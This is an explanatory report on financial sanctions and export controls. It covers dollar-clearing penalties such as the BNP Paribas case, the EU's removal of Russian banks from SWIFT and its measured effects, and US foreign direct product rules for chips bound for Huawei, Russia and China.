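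BNP forfeited $8.83 billion and paid a $140 million fine, for a total of $8.97 billion, which federal and state agencies shared. Thirteen employees had to leave, including the group's chief operating officer, according to the Justice Department's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*. Some accounts give a much larger figure for the conduct, such as the more than $190 billion of disguised transactions reported in the Money Laundering Bulletin's *BNP Paribas pays $8.9bn, senior staff exit over US sanctions breaches*. The difference is probably due in part to Iranian payments that were legal under the U-turn exemption when BNP made them.

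New York's financial regulator also suspended some of BNP's dollar clearing for 2015, mainly for its oil, gas and commodity finance business. BNP had six months to prepare, and it said the affected units would clear their dollars through another bank, with "no material impact" on clients, as FOW's *BNP ban casts doubt over US clearing franchise* reported. The regulator also barred BNP for two years from clearing dollars for unaffiliated banks in New York and London. These penalties were mild compared with losing all access to dollar clearing, after which a bank would have had trouble finding another bank willing to clear dollars in its place.

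The Federal Reserve (2014) and the French banking supervisor jointly issued an order against BNP that required the bank to comply with US sanctions law worldwide.

### Why banks refuse lawful payments

The plea agreement set the $140 million fine at twice what BNP had gained from its offence, which implies a gain of about $70 million. The total penalty was 128 times that gain. At the same rates, a bank would earn about $160,000 from an illegal $20 million payment and pay about $20 million in penalties if caught. It would lose money on average if the authorities punished more than one in 128 of these payments.

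BNP's case was extreme because the bank hid what it was doing and, according to prosecutors, failed to cooperate fully. Banks that make honest mistakes usually pay far less. But OFAC can fine a bank that did not know it was breaking the rules, and the regulators' manual puts the maximum civil penalty at no less than twice the value of the transaction, which for the refiner's payment would be at least $40 million. A New York bank earns so little from passing a payment along that refusing an odd-looking one is often cheaper than paying staff to check whether it is legal.

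Some of the best evidence of this over-compliance comes from payments that the American government wanted banks to make. In 2007, as part of nuclear talks, Washington agreed to let North Korea recover its $25 million from Banco Delta Asia, but for months no commercial bank would transfer the money. It finally moved through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank to a small Russian bank.

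In 2016, after the nuclear agreement with Iran, Secretary of State John Kerry encouraged European banks to take up business that the agreement had made legal. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, replied in *The Wall Street Journal* that HSBC had no intention of doing any new business involving Iran. Levey knew the rules well, having previously run the Treasury's campaign to isolate Iranian banks.

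The total amount of lawful business lost is harder to measure. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that the number of active correspondent banks had fallen by about a fifth since 2011, although the value of payments had grown. Sanctions may have contributed, but banks also have to check customers for money laundering, and small countries often bring in too little business to cover the cost of those checks. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, warns that even symbolic sanctions can discourage banks from operating in developing countries. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the correspondent banking figures how much of the decline sanctions caused.

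### The court and other recent targets

On February 6, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which authorised sanctions on people connected with the International Criminal Court. The order relied on IEEPA, which is also used to sanction arms dealers and terrorists. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, was sanctioned first. By the end of the year, the sanctions list also included eight judges, among them Nicolas Guillou, and two deputy prosecutors. In October 2026, the Treasury added the court itself.

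These sanctions reach far beyond payments cleared in dollars. When a Dutch bank sends a judge's salary to a French bank in euros, no American bank handles the payment, so none can freeze it. But the order also allows sanctions on anyone who gives a listed person material support, including services. European banks that serve a listed judge therefore risk losing access to banks in New York, and some have refused transfers that European law allowed.

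The Treasury has kept using its powers over foreign banks. In June 2025 it barred American institutions from transferring funds to or from two Mexican banks, CIBanco and Intercam, and a brokerage, Vector, under a newer law against fentanyl trafficking. The local regulator took over their management before the ban took effect, as in Macao twenty years earlier. In October 2025 the Treasury used section 311 itself to cut off Huione, a Cambodian financial group that it accused of laundering money for online scammers and North Korean hackers.

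### Compared with cutting a bank off from SWIFT

The United States can do all of this by giving orders to its own banks, without an EU regulation or help from SWIFT. In the refiner's case, SWIFT would deliver every message as usual, but the money would still stop at Bank A.

Losing dollar clearing is also harder to work around than losing SWIFT, because a bank cut off from SWIFT can still telephone a willing correspondent. If a bank has SWIFT but no correspondent, it can send messages to New York but has no account there to debit. Many of Iran's banks were in roughly this position after SWIFT reconnected them in 2016.

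Dollar sanctions can also be much more precise than disconnection from SWIFT, which cuts off an entire bank, including its innocent customers. A New York bank can freeze one payment to one person. But an order to block payments in New York covers only those that pass through American banks, while a SWIFT ban hampers payments in every currency. The threat to close correspondent accounts partly makes up for this, since it can deter foreign banks from handling sanctioned parties' payments in other currencies too.

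How much this matters depends on how widely people use dollars. According to Fishman, the dollar is involved in nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions and makes up 57% of central banks' reserves, against about 20% for the euro. In early 2025, the dollar accounted for about half of international payments over SWIFT by value. Its share is highest in currency trading partly because traders often go through dollars to exchange two smaller currencies. A company that swaps Turkish lira for Kenyan shillings may therefore create two dollar payments without asking for dollars.

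Some dollar payments avoid New York. If two customers use the same bank in Geneva, they can pay each other in dollars and the bank only has to update its own books. Sudanese banks did this in the first step of BNP's scheme. But the satellite banks still had to go through New York to pay people who banked elsewhere, and BNP had to hide the names at that step.

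## What did disconnecting Russian banks from SWIFT achieve?

Removing Russian banks from SWIFT almost ended euro payments through those banks, but it did not stop Russia's foreign trade. The EU first disconnected seven banks in March 2022 and left out the two that handled most energy payments. Russia therefore kept earning money from oil and gas, and many companies could move their business to a bank that was still connected. The EU has kept adding banks to close these gaps, and its ban covered more than 100 by July 2026.

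### The threat of 2014

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. That August, with Russian troops fighting in eastern Ukraine, Britain urged other EU governments to consider cutting Russia off from SWIFT, and the European Parliament made a similar call in September. Alexei Kudrin, a former Russian finance minister, estimated that a cutoff could shrink Russia's economy by 5%. SWIFT said it would not respond to political pressure by disconnecting anyone on its own initiative, and the EU governments did not order a cutoff at the time.

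The EU instead stopped five large state-owned banks from raising long-term money on its capital markets. Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024), in *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*, estimate that even this restriction cut euro payments into sanctioned banks' accounts by 59% that year and payments out of them by 50%.

The threat also led Russia's central bank to build its own messaging system, SPFS. According to *Russia's war on Ukraine*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Stamegna and Boehm, 2022), SPFS had about 400 users by March 2022 and operated within Russia. SWIFT had more than 11,000 users, so SPFS could not replace it in foreign trade. But Russian banks had also used SWIFT to message each other. A cutoff in 2014 might have disrupted payments inside Russia, and SPFS made such disruption much less likely by 2022.

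In September 2021 the European Parliament again recommended considering cutting Russia off from SWIFT, this time to deter further aggression. Russia invaded Ukraine five months later. Its leaders may have doubted that Europe would impose a cutoff or thought Russia could withstand it, and by then they had good grounds for both beliefs.

### Who hesitated in 2022, and why

Ukraine's government asked for a SWIFT ban as soon as Russia invaded on February 24, 2022. President Biden said that day that a ban remained an option but that the rest of Europe did not want one yet. The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, wanted to keep it in reserve. Russia supplied more than half of Germany's imported gas and about 40% of Italy's, and the two countries' energy companies needed a way to pay for it. Italian, French and Austrian banks had also lent tens of billions of dollars to Russian borrowers, who might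 not be able to repay if they lost their payment links.

The resistance lasted two days, until February 26, when the European Commission, the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Italy announced that they would remove "selected" Russian banks from SWIFT. Because the ban covered only some banks, Germany and Italy could agree to it and keep buying Russian gas.

*Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345*, adopted on March 1, 2022, turned the announcement into law. It forbade anyone to provide specialised financial messaging services to seven banks from March 12: Bank Otkritie, Novikombank, Promsvyazbank, Bank Rossiya, Sovcombank, VEB and VTB. The ban also covered any company in Russia that was more than 50% owned by one of them. As with Iran in 2012, SWIFT had to comply.

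Stamegna and Boehm explain that Sberbank, Russia's largest lender, and Gazprombank stayed connected because they were the main banks for oil and gas payments. The seven banks that lost access were easier to cut off. All were already on Western asset-freeze lists, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *EU Imposes Measure to Remove 7 Russian Banks from SWIFT Network* (2022). The EU itself did not freeze the assets of four of them until April 8.

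The exemption soon became useful to Moscow. At the end of March President Putin decreed that European gas buyers had to open accounts at Gazprombank, pay euros or dollars into them and let the bank convert the money into roubles. Buyers could hardly have done this if the EU had disconnected Gazprombank.

### From seven banks to more than a hundred

In June 2022 the EU removed Sberbank, Credit Bank of Moscow and Rosselkhozbank, the state agricultural bank, from SWIFT. In the same sanctions package, it agreed to stop importing most Russian oil, so it needed Sberbank less for oil payments. Gazprombank kept its connection because Europe was still buying gas.

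The list then hardly changed for more than two years before growing quickly.

| Date | What the EU did | Russian banks under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Removed the first seven | 7 |
| June 2022 | Added Sberbank and two others | 10 |
| February 2025 | Added 13, mostly regional banks | 23 |
| July 2025 | Added 22 and banned nearly all transactions with the whole list | 45 |
| October 2025 | Added five, including Alfa-Bank | 50 |
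| Early July 2026 | Position after a further package | about 70 |
| July 23, 2026 | Added 33 | more than 100 |
| November 23, 2026 | Proposed adding about 60 | more than 160 if adopted |

The most important change came in July 2025, when the EU turned the messaging ban into a transaction ban. The EU had mainly barred SWIFT from serving these banks, and it now barred every European bank and company from dealing with them, however they communicated.

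The EU's 21st package, adopted in July 2026, brought the total above 100, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). Subtracting the 33 banks it added gives the table's figure of about 70. The EU also froze the assets of 94 banks and major financial institutions. Reuters reported that these included Rosselkhozbank and the banking arms of two online retailers, Wildberries and Ozon. On November 16 the EU froze the assets of nearly 50 more banks and financial institutions, according to Xinhua's *EU adds 113 individuals, entities to Russia sanctions list* (2026). The asset-freeze totals can't be added to those in the table because the EU keeps separate lists for freezes and transaction bans, and many banks are on both.

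A week later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented the proposed 22nd package. "All 60 banks will be removed from the SWIFT system", she said, according to Anadolu's *European Commission presents latest sanctions package against Russia* (2026). Member states must approve the package unanimously before it takes effect.

The EU has also acted against SPFS, Russia's alternative to SWIFT. In June 2024 it forbade EU companies operating outside Russia to connect to SPFS and gave itself the power to ban transactions with foreign banks that use it. By then Russia's central bank counted more than 150 foreign users. That November the US Treasury warned that joining SPFS could also lead to American sanctions. A bank in Central Asia now has to weigh easier payments with Russia against the possible loss of its business in Europe and the United States.

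The 21st package applied this to a Kyrgyz bank connected to SPFS and banned transactions with three other non-Russian banks for helping to evade sanctions, according to The Sofia Globe's *EU's 21st package of sanctions on Russia*. The EU has long objected to American secondary sanctions, but these bans put similar pressure on foreign banks. They also go well beyond what Farrell and Newman, writing in 2019, thought the EU could do.

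### How a removed bank can still get paid

Suppose that in early 2023 a Dutch company owed €1 million to a Russian fertiliser producer with an account at Rosselkhozbank. The EU had removed that bank from SWIFT but had not yet frozen its assets. The Dutch company's bank could still pay the money into Rosselkhozbank's correspondent account at another European bank, and Rosselkhozbank could credit the producer in roubles. The banks just had to confirm the payment some other way.

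The European Commission's *Specialised financial messaging services* (2023), a Q&A on the ban, explicitly allows banks to exchange financial messages by other means, such as paper, fax or email, for lawful trade. The ban applied to messaging companies, so a Russian bank did not break it by sending a fax. It covered the banks' foreign branches but not their subsidiaries outside Russia, which are separate companies under local law.

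If the EU had frozen Rosselkhozbank's assets, the payment would have been illegal even if the banks had sent the instructions by fax. The Dutch bank could not have made money available to Rosselkhozbank, and the correspondent would have had to hold whatever was already in the account. A transaction ban would also have stopped the payment, but would not by itself have frozen Rosselkhozbank's existing property. Both measures are stricter in law than removal from SWIFT, which makes a payment slower and riskier but does not forbid it.

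Removal from SWIFT can have almost the same effect as an asset freeze, though the law treats them very differently, because a bank may decide that a faxed payment instruction isn't worth the trouble of checking.

### What happened to euro payments

The best evidence comes from TARGET2, the system euro-area central banks used to settle large payments until March 2023. It handled about 350,000 payments a day. Drott and colleagues, two of whom work at Germany's central bank, used confidential TARGET2 records to follow more than 500 Russian bank accounts each business day from January 2021 to March 2023.

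The researchers compared changes at sanctioned Russian banks with changes at other Russian banks over the same period. Suppose payments through a sanctioned bank fell from €100 million to €1 million, while those through an unsanctioned bank fell from €100 million to €50 million. The war and general caution about Russia might explain the second fall. The method assumes that without sanctions the first bank's payments would also have fallen to €50 million, so it attributes the further drop to €1 million, a 98% reduction, to sanctions.

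On this measure, the 2022 sanctions reduced payments both into and out of the targeted banks by about 92%. When the economists separated the sanctions by type, they found that removal from SWIFT reduced payments by at least 99.9%. Their estimates imply a fall of about 99% for asset freezes and 89% for capital-market restrictions. They conclude that SWIFT removal had the largest effect, which is surprising because a freeze is legally stricter.

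That ranking is weaker than it looks, because both measures cut payments almost to zero and the order partly reverses when the economists compare payments between individual pairs of accounts. In that comparison, freezes reduced payments out of Russian accounts by 99.6% and SWIFT removal reduced them by 99.5%. The estimates for these two measures remain, but the overall 92% effect and the effect of capital-market restrictions disappear.

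The effects of the two measures are also hard to separate, because by March 2023 the EU had frozen the assets of nine of the ten banks it had removed from SWIFT, all except Rosselkhozbank. The model also has no variable for American sanctions. The United States froze VTB's assets on the day of the invasion, for example, so a European bank may have refused a VTB payment for fear of the US Treasury, even if the refusal is counted as an effect of SWIFT removal.

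The timing supports this suspicion. Payments fell by about 99% after each SWIFT ban was announced but before it took effect. The banks could still exchange SWIFT messages during those days, so losing access cannot explain the drop. Banks probably stopped making payments because they expected the ban, feared other sanctions or saw no point in starting business they would soon have to end.

The study is less informative about Russia as a whole. If a customer moved from VTB to a Russian bank still connected to SWIFT, payments would fall at VTB and rise at the banks it was being compared with. The economists looked for such spillovers by comparing connected Russian banks with banks in other countries. Payments through the Russian banks did not change detectably compared with those in Armenia or Azerbaijan, but fell by about half compared with those in China. These comparisons show no obvious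 surge, though a general decline could have hidden diverted payments. The Bundesbank's *Lower TARGET2 payment flows due to EU sanctions against Russia* (2023) points out that the data also exclude other payment systems, such as China's, and cannot rule out evasion.

Trade figures are even harder to interpret. By the European Commission's count, EU exports to Russia were 66% lower in 2025 than in 2021, and imports from Russia were 83% lower. But the EU had directly banned many of these goods, and European companies had other reasons to leave Russia. The yuan's share of Russian trade invoices grew from 2022, which may reflect companies avoiding Western banks, but we can't tell from this how much the SWIFT disconnection mattered compared with asset freezes.

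### Shock, adaptation and cost

The rouble lost about a third of its value against the dollar within two weeks of the invasion, and Russia's central bank more than doubled its main interest rate to 20%. Most of this panic came before the first seven banks lost access to SWIFT on March 12, though commentators often count it among the ban's effects. The announcement of the ban on February 26 may have contributed. Western governments also blocked the central bank's foreign reserves at the end of February, which probably mattered more because it limited Russia's ability to support the rouble.

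A bank could get into serious trouble without being disconnected from SWIFT, as Sberbank did in those weeks. According to Stamegna and Boehm, the European Central Bank judged Sberbank's European arm likely to fail and ordered it to close, but Sberbank did not lose access to SWIFT until June.

People who think the ban achieved little can point to how Russia's economy performed afterward. By May 2022 the rouble was stronger than before the invasion, and high energy prices gave Russia a record trade surplus that year. The economy shrank by only 1% to 2% in 2022, then grew by about 4% a year in 2023 and 2024, partly because of military spending. The EU also had to add more than 90 banks to the original ten, which is evidence that removing the first ten had not isolated Russia.

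But the ban may have imposed costs that don't show up in growth figures. The Russian subsidiary of Austria's Raiffeisen stayed on SWIFT, and its annual profit rose from less than €500 million in 2021 to about €2 billion in 2022. Some of this came from trading a volatile currency, but customers also paid a lot to use a bank that could still send money abroad. In 2024 Russian importers reported waiting weeks for payments to reach China and paying intermediaries several per cent of the payment's value. A 4% fee could easily exceed an importer's profit on a shipment.

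The delays with China probably had more to do with President Biden's order of December 2023, which put foreign banks' American correspondent accounts at risk, than with SWIFT. The delays became much worse after the order, although Chinese banks had the same access to SWIFT as before.

Russia's demands are better evidence that disconnection mattered. Russia repeatedly asked for Rosselkhozbank's return to SWIFT during the UN-backed deal on Black Sea grain exports, and cited the failure to reconnect the bank when it left the deal in July 2023. In March 2025 the Kremlin made the same demand a condition for a truce at sea. Washington offered to help restore Russian access to payment systems for farm exports, but only the EU could lift its SWIFT ban, and it refused. Russia's negotiators may have wanted a symbolic concession as well as easier payments. But they kept asking to reconnect a bank that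 could legally receive money by fax, which suggests that this alternative did not work well.

By 2026 Russia's economy was weaker. The European Commission reported a 0.2% contraction in the first quarter, and a European intelligence report seen by Reuters warned in June of an "explosive" banking crisis. The Commission presents such figures as proof that sanctions are working, but it is defending its own policy, and four years of war have also strained the economy. The evidence supports the narrower claim that disconnection made foreign payments slower and more expensive, especially for customers who couldn't change banks, but did not by itself prevent Russia from paying for the war.

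### Why Russia was a harder target than Iran

The first Russian ban covered a much smaller share of the country's banks than the Iranian one. In 2012 SWIFT removed about 24 of some 44 connected Iranian institutions. Russia had 333 banks in February 2022, according to Retail Banker International's *Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banking*, so the seven in the first ban were only 2% of them. Counting banks understates the effect, because 13 banks held 77% of the sector's assets. The first seven held about a quarter. The ban grew by only three banks in June 2022, but one of them was Sberbank, which held about another third, so the ban then covered most of the sector's assets.

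These proportions are also why each bank added in the later rounds probably mattered less. Most of the banks the EU has listed since 2025 are small. They became worth listing because Russian companies could use them to replace the large banks.

The EU also agreed to an embargo on Iranian oil before it ordered the SWIFT ban, whereas it started with SWIFT in Russia's case. It first removed seven Russian banks and protected energy payments, then removed Sberbank three months later, when it agreed to an oil embargo. That embargo did not start until December 2022, which gave Russia time to find new buyers while prices were high.

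Europe had far more to lose from disconnecting Russian banks than it had from disconnecting Iranian ones. Before the invasion, Russia exported nearly 8 million barrels of oil and oil products a day, about three times what Iran had exported in 2011. The EU had bought roughly a fifth of Iran's oil exports, which other producers could replace. The EU bought about half of Russia's and depended even more on Russian gas, which came largely through pipelines that no other supplier could use.

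## How did US export controls come to cover chips made abroad?

The United States extended its export controls to foreign-made chips by claiming authority over the American technology and machines used to make them. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer may need an American licence even if it contains no American parts. Officials first used this power on a large scale in 2020, against the Chinese company Huawei. They later applied it to Russia and to China's AI industry. Since 2025, they have sold exceptions to their chip controls.

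### One chip, four tests

US export controls cover chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Whether the rule applies depends on what American technology or equipment was used to make a product, what the product is, where it is going and who receives it. The rule has many versions, and each sets these tests differently.

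Suppose a design firm in Shenzhen draws up a camera chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and the buyer is a company that the Entity List marks with "footnote 1", the label created for Huawei. The version for such companies, set out in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), works as follows:

- **Technology and equipment.** The chip passes this test if a machine essential to making or testing it is itself the product of specified American technology. The machine can come from California, but a Dutch or Japanese one also counts if its maker used that technology. One such machine is enough.
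- **Product.** This version covers any item, so it doesn't matter that a camera chip has no obvious military use.
- **Destination.** The listed company could take delivery in Mexico and the rule would still apply.
- **Recipient.** The listed company is the purchaser, which is enough. It would also be enough if the chip were going into equipment that the company had ordered from someone else.

The Taiwanese factory therefore needs an American licence if it knows, or has good reason to suspect, who the buyer is. If the buyer were an unlisted Chinese phone maker, the factory could ship the camera chip without a licence. But if that phone maker ordered a powerful AI processor, another version of the rule would apply because of the type of chip and its destination.

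American law had long covered some foreign goods under a different test, the de minimis rule, which applies when controlled American content exceeds a set share of a product's value. The threshold is usually 25%, or 10% for goods going to a few countries such as Iran. If the camera chip sells for $40 and contains $2 of controlled American content, the share is 5% and the rule doesn't apply. The cost of the machines that made the chip doesn't count toward that share. A manufacturer can get below the threshold by replacing American parts, but to escape the direct product rule it would have to replace its factory's equipment.

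### Huawei

The direct product rule, which dates from 1959, kept foreign factories from using American technology to make goods that American factories could not freely export. For sixty years it covered mainly military items and satellites and caused little controversy, according to *Out of Control* (Teter, 2026).

By 2019, Huawei had become the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, and a congressional committee had warned in 2012 that it could pose a spying threat (Mulligan and Linebaugh, *Huawei and U.S. Law*, 2021). The Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, which stopped unlicensed exports to it from the United States. But Huawei could still design its own phone chips and have them made by Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. These chips generally contained too little American content for the de minimis rule to apply, and the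 old direct product rule did not cover ordinary phone chips.

On May 15, 2020, BIS announced a new version of the foreign direct product rule to "narrowly and strategically target" Huawei's chip purchases (quoted in Winston & Strawn's *BIS Closes Loopholes for Huawei*). It covered chips designed by Huawei or its listed affiliates and made in foreign factories with American technology. But Huawei could still buy finished chips that other companies had designed, such as phone processors from Taiwan's MediaTek.

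BIS closed that gap on August 17 by dropping the requirement that Huawei had designed the item. BIS's question-and-answer document *Foreign Direct Product Rules* explains that since then, Huawei has only had to be a party to the transaction in almost any role, including an intermediate one. Teter points out that because the rule doesn't limit the type of product, it can even stop a European carmaker from selling a sedan to a listed company.

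The American disk-drive maker Seagate decided that the August rule did not cover its foreign-made drives and sold Huawei more than 7 million of them, even though its two main competitors had stopped supplying Huawei. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty.

Huawei's annual reports show what happened to its sales, in billions of yuan. The consumer business is mostly phones.

| Year | Total revenue | Consumer business |
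|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 858.8 | 467.3 |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 482.9 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 243.4 |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 214.5 |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 251.5 |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 339.0 |

Huawei's sales held up in 2020 because TSMC kept delivering existing orders until mid-September and Huawei had stockpiled chips. In 2021, its total revenue fell by 29% and its consumer revenue by half. Its phone shipments fell from about 240 million in 2019 to roughly 35 million in 2021.

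The direct product rule was not the only cause of this decline. Huawei's new phones had lost Google's apps after the 2019 listing, which hurt sales outside China. Huawei also sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, so the later figures exclude Honor's sales. But Huawei said it sold Honor because it could no longer get components, so that part of the decline was at least an indirect effect of the controls.

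The controls were also looser in practice than the rule's text suggests. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, many of them for less advanced technology. The rule severely damaged Huawei's consumer business, where revenue in 2024 was still 30% lower than in 2020, but the company's total revenue that year was only 3% below its 2020 peak.

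### Why foreign chipmakers comply

Huawei provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, yet TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders after the May 2020 rule. TSMC could have lost much more by defying the rule, because it depends on three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, for many of its machines and for the parts and servicing that keep them running. Its customers also design most of their chips with software from Synopsys, Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA, all based in the United States.

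Other stages of production are even more concentrated. Only the Dutch company ASML can build the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips (Farrell 2026, *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*). ASML makes part of the machines' light source in San Diego. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so a customer it turns away has few other suppliers.

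TSMC's choice was like a foreign bank's decision to drop an Iranian customer to keep its account in New York. But the United States sees much less of the chip trade than of dollar payments, because a chip can go straight from Taiwan to China. The rule therefore works only if the chipmaker knows who its customer is and applies for a licence.

In October 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a piece of silicon made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. It matched one TSMC had made for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million such pieces. In January 2025, BIS responded by telling chip factories to presume that many advanced chips are restricted unless the designer is approved or the factory can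 show otherwise.

### Russia and Belarus

In early February 2022 there were still only four direct product rules, according to Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions* (2022). One covered footnote 1 companies, and the other three covered military items, satellites, and goods under strict security controls. None barred a Taiwanese distributor from selling ordinary commercial chips to an unlisted company in Russia.

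On February 24, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States introduced two more versions, which it soon extended to Belarus. One applies countrywide and covers any foreign-made item on the US control list, including many with mainly civilian uses. The other covers almost any product sold to designated military users, according to BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024). The United States exempted shipments from more than 30 countries because their governments had agreed to adopt similar controls.

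Russia's imports of such goods dropped sharply at first but soon recovered. The Kyiv School of Economics counted $8.8 billion of imported "battlefield goods" in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. This category includes chips and other electronics found in Russian weapons. Much of the supply came through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

The controls did make these goods more expensive. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of controlled goods that China exported to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for the same goods sold elsewhere. Payment problems may also have raised prices, so we can't attribute the whole difference to export controls.

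The rule probably worked better against Huawei than against Russia because Huawei needed huge quantities of advanced chips from one manufacturer. Russian missiles and drones mostly use older chips that distributors worldwide sell by the million. A trading company in Hong Kong can buy a few thousand without attracting attention. The factories that make these chips may depend on American equipment, but the resale market has no central hub.

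### AI chips for China

Before October 2022, a Chinese company that was not on the Entity List could generally buy the best AI chips. Most came from Nvidia, which designs its chips in California and has TSMC make them. The United States could have added more companies to the list one by one, but a new company could have bought chips in their place.

On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted whole categories of chips. Its advanced computing rule covers foreign-made chips above certain performance thresholds, and computers that contain them, if they are going to China. A separate rule covers any item for a supercomputer in China, and a third, "footnote 4", covers almost any chip or other product for 28 listed Chinese organisations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes American controls as aiming to keep the lead in advanced chips and AI and to slow China's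 development of competing capabilities. These aims are much broader than keeping specific goods out of weapons.

Nvidia responded with slower chips that stayed within the limits. BIS tightened the thresholds a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. The 2023 changes also closed a gap that had let a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia buy chips that its parent could not. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, sales to companies headquartered in China have needed a licence since November 2023, wherever the buyer is, and BIS confirmed this in guidance in May 2026.

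### Chipmaking machines and American allies

China could also avoid the controls by making its own chips, so the United States tried to deny it the machines needed to do so. It couldn't do this well alone, because several of the most important machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. Under American pressure, the Dutch government had kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019. In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to restrict some less advanced equipment too, and their rules took effect later that year.

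This left out machines made in other countries, including those American companies make in Singapore and Malaysia. On December 2, 2024, BIS brought them under two new direct product rules. One covers specified advanced equipment going to China. The other, the "footnote 5" rule, covers a wider range of machines for certain listed Chinese chip factories.

These rules also treat a machine as subject to US export controls if it contains a chip made with specified American technology. Since nearly every modern machine contains such a chip, the rules cover almost all the equipment on BIS's list. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt because they had their own controls, but South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia were not. According to the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026), the number of direct product rules had grown from four to eleven by October 2026.

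The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would put much more pressure on the exempt allies. As introduced, it would ban exports to China of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before EUV, and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It also covers servicing, which would affect machines China has already bought because they need regular calibration, software updates and repairs.

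Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States applied the direct product rule to their companies. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American officials can claim this authority because ASML's lithography machines and etching machines from Japan's Tokyo Electron rely on some American technology. Penalties could include fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to that technology.

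The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on April 22, but it had not become law by early December. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). At a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

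Like the 2012 law on SWIFT and Iran, the bill would let allies either adopt the American policy themselves or have the United States impose it on their companies. Europe has more to lose this time, because SWIFT did very little business with Iranian banks, while China is one of ASML's largest markets. Farrell notes that China could also retaliate by withholding rare-earth metals.

### Licences in return for revenue

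In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling even the H20 to China. It reversed the decision that summer, and Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In late 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200 in exchange for a 25% share. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power by BIS's measure.

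Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told congressional investigators on December 1, 2026, how he and Trump arrived at that number. Trump had opened at 50% and Huang had suggested 15%, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). Huang also said Nvidia would pay 25% on sales of its newer Blackwell chips if the government asked.

A January 15, 2026, rule set security conditions and let officials consider H200 applications case by case. Nvidia may ship China at most half as many of these chips as it ships to US customers, and production for China may not use factory capacity that US customers need. Chinese buyers must also screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026).

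The government collects its share as a 25% tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States on their way to China, much like the old "U-turn" payments for Iran. This detour lets the government tax the chips as imports, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

A 25% fee does not make the H200 less useful to China's armed forces, so it cannot justify selling the chip if the chip is too dangerous to export. If the chip is safe, there is no security reason to restrict it. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, made a similar objection to the H20 deal, saying that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". The administration can answer that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and pay for American research, but BIS gave a different purpose for the controls in 2022.

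### How many chips China gets

By November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, according to files released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. To ship them all under the 50% limit, Nvidia would have to supply American customers with at least 1.16 million.

Far fewer chips seem to have reached China, because Beijing also restricted them. It wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, so it has approved imports case by case. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that companies had to keep most of their allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reports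 cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. At about $27,000 a chip, a price reported in late 2025, this would be roughly 90,000 chips and would bring the US government about $600 million. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would be worth about $16 billion. Some of those chips may have been sold in earlier quarters or may still have belonged to Nvidia or its distributors, but the 600,000 count could also be too high. On November 17, Nvidia said without explanation that it had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more.

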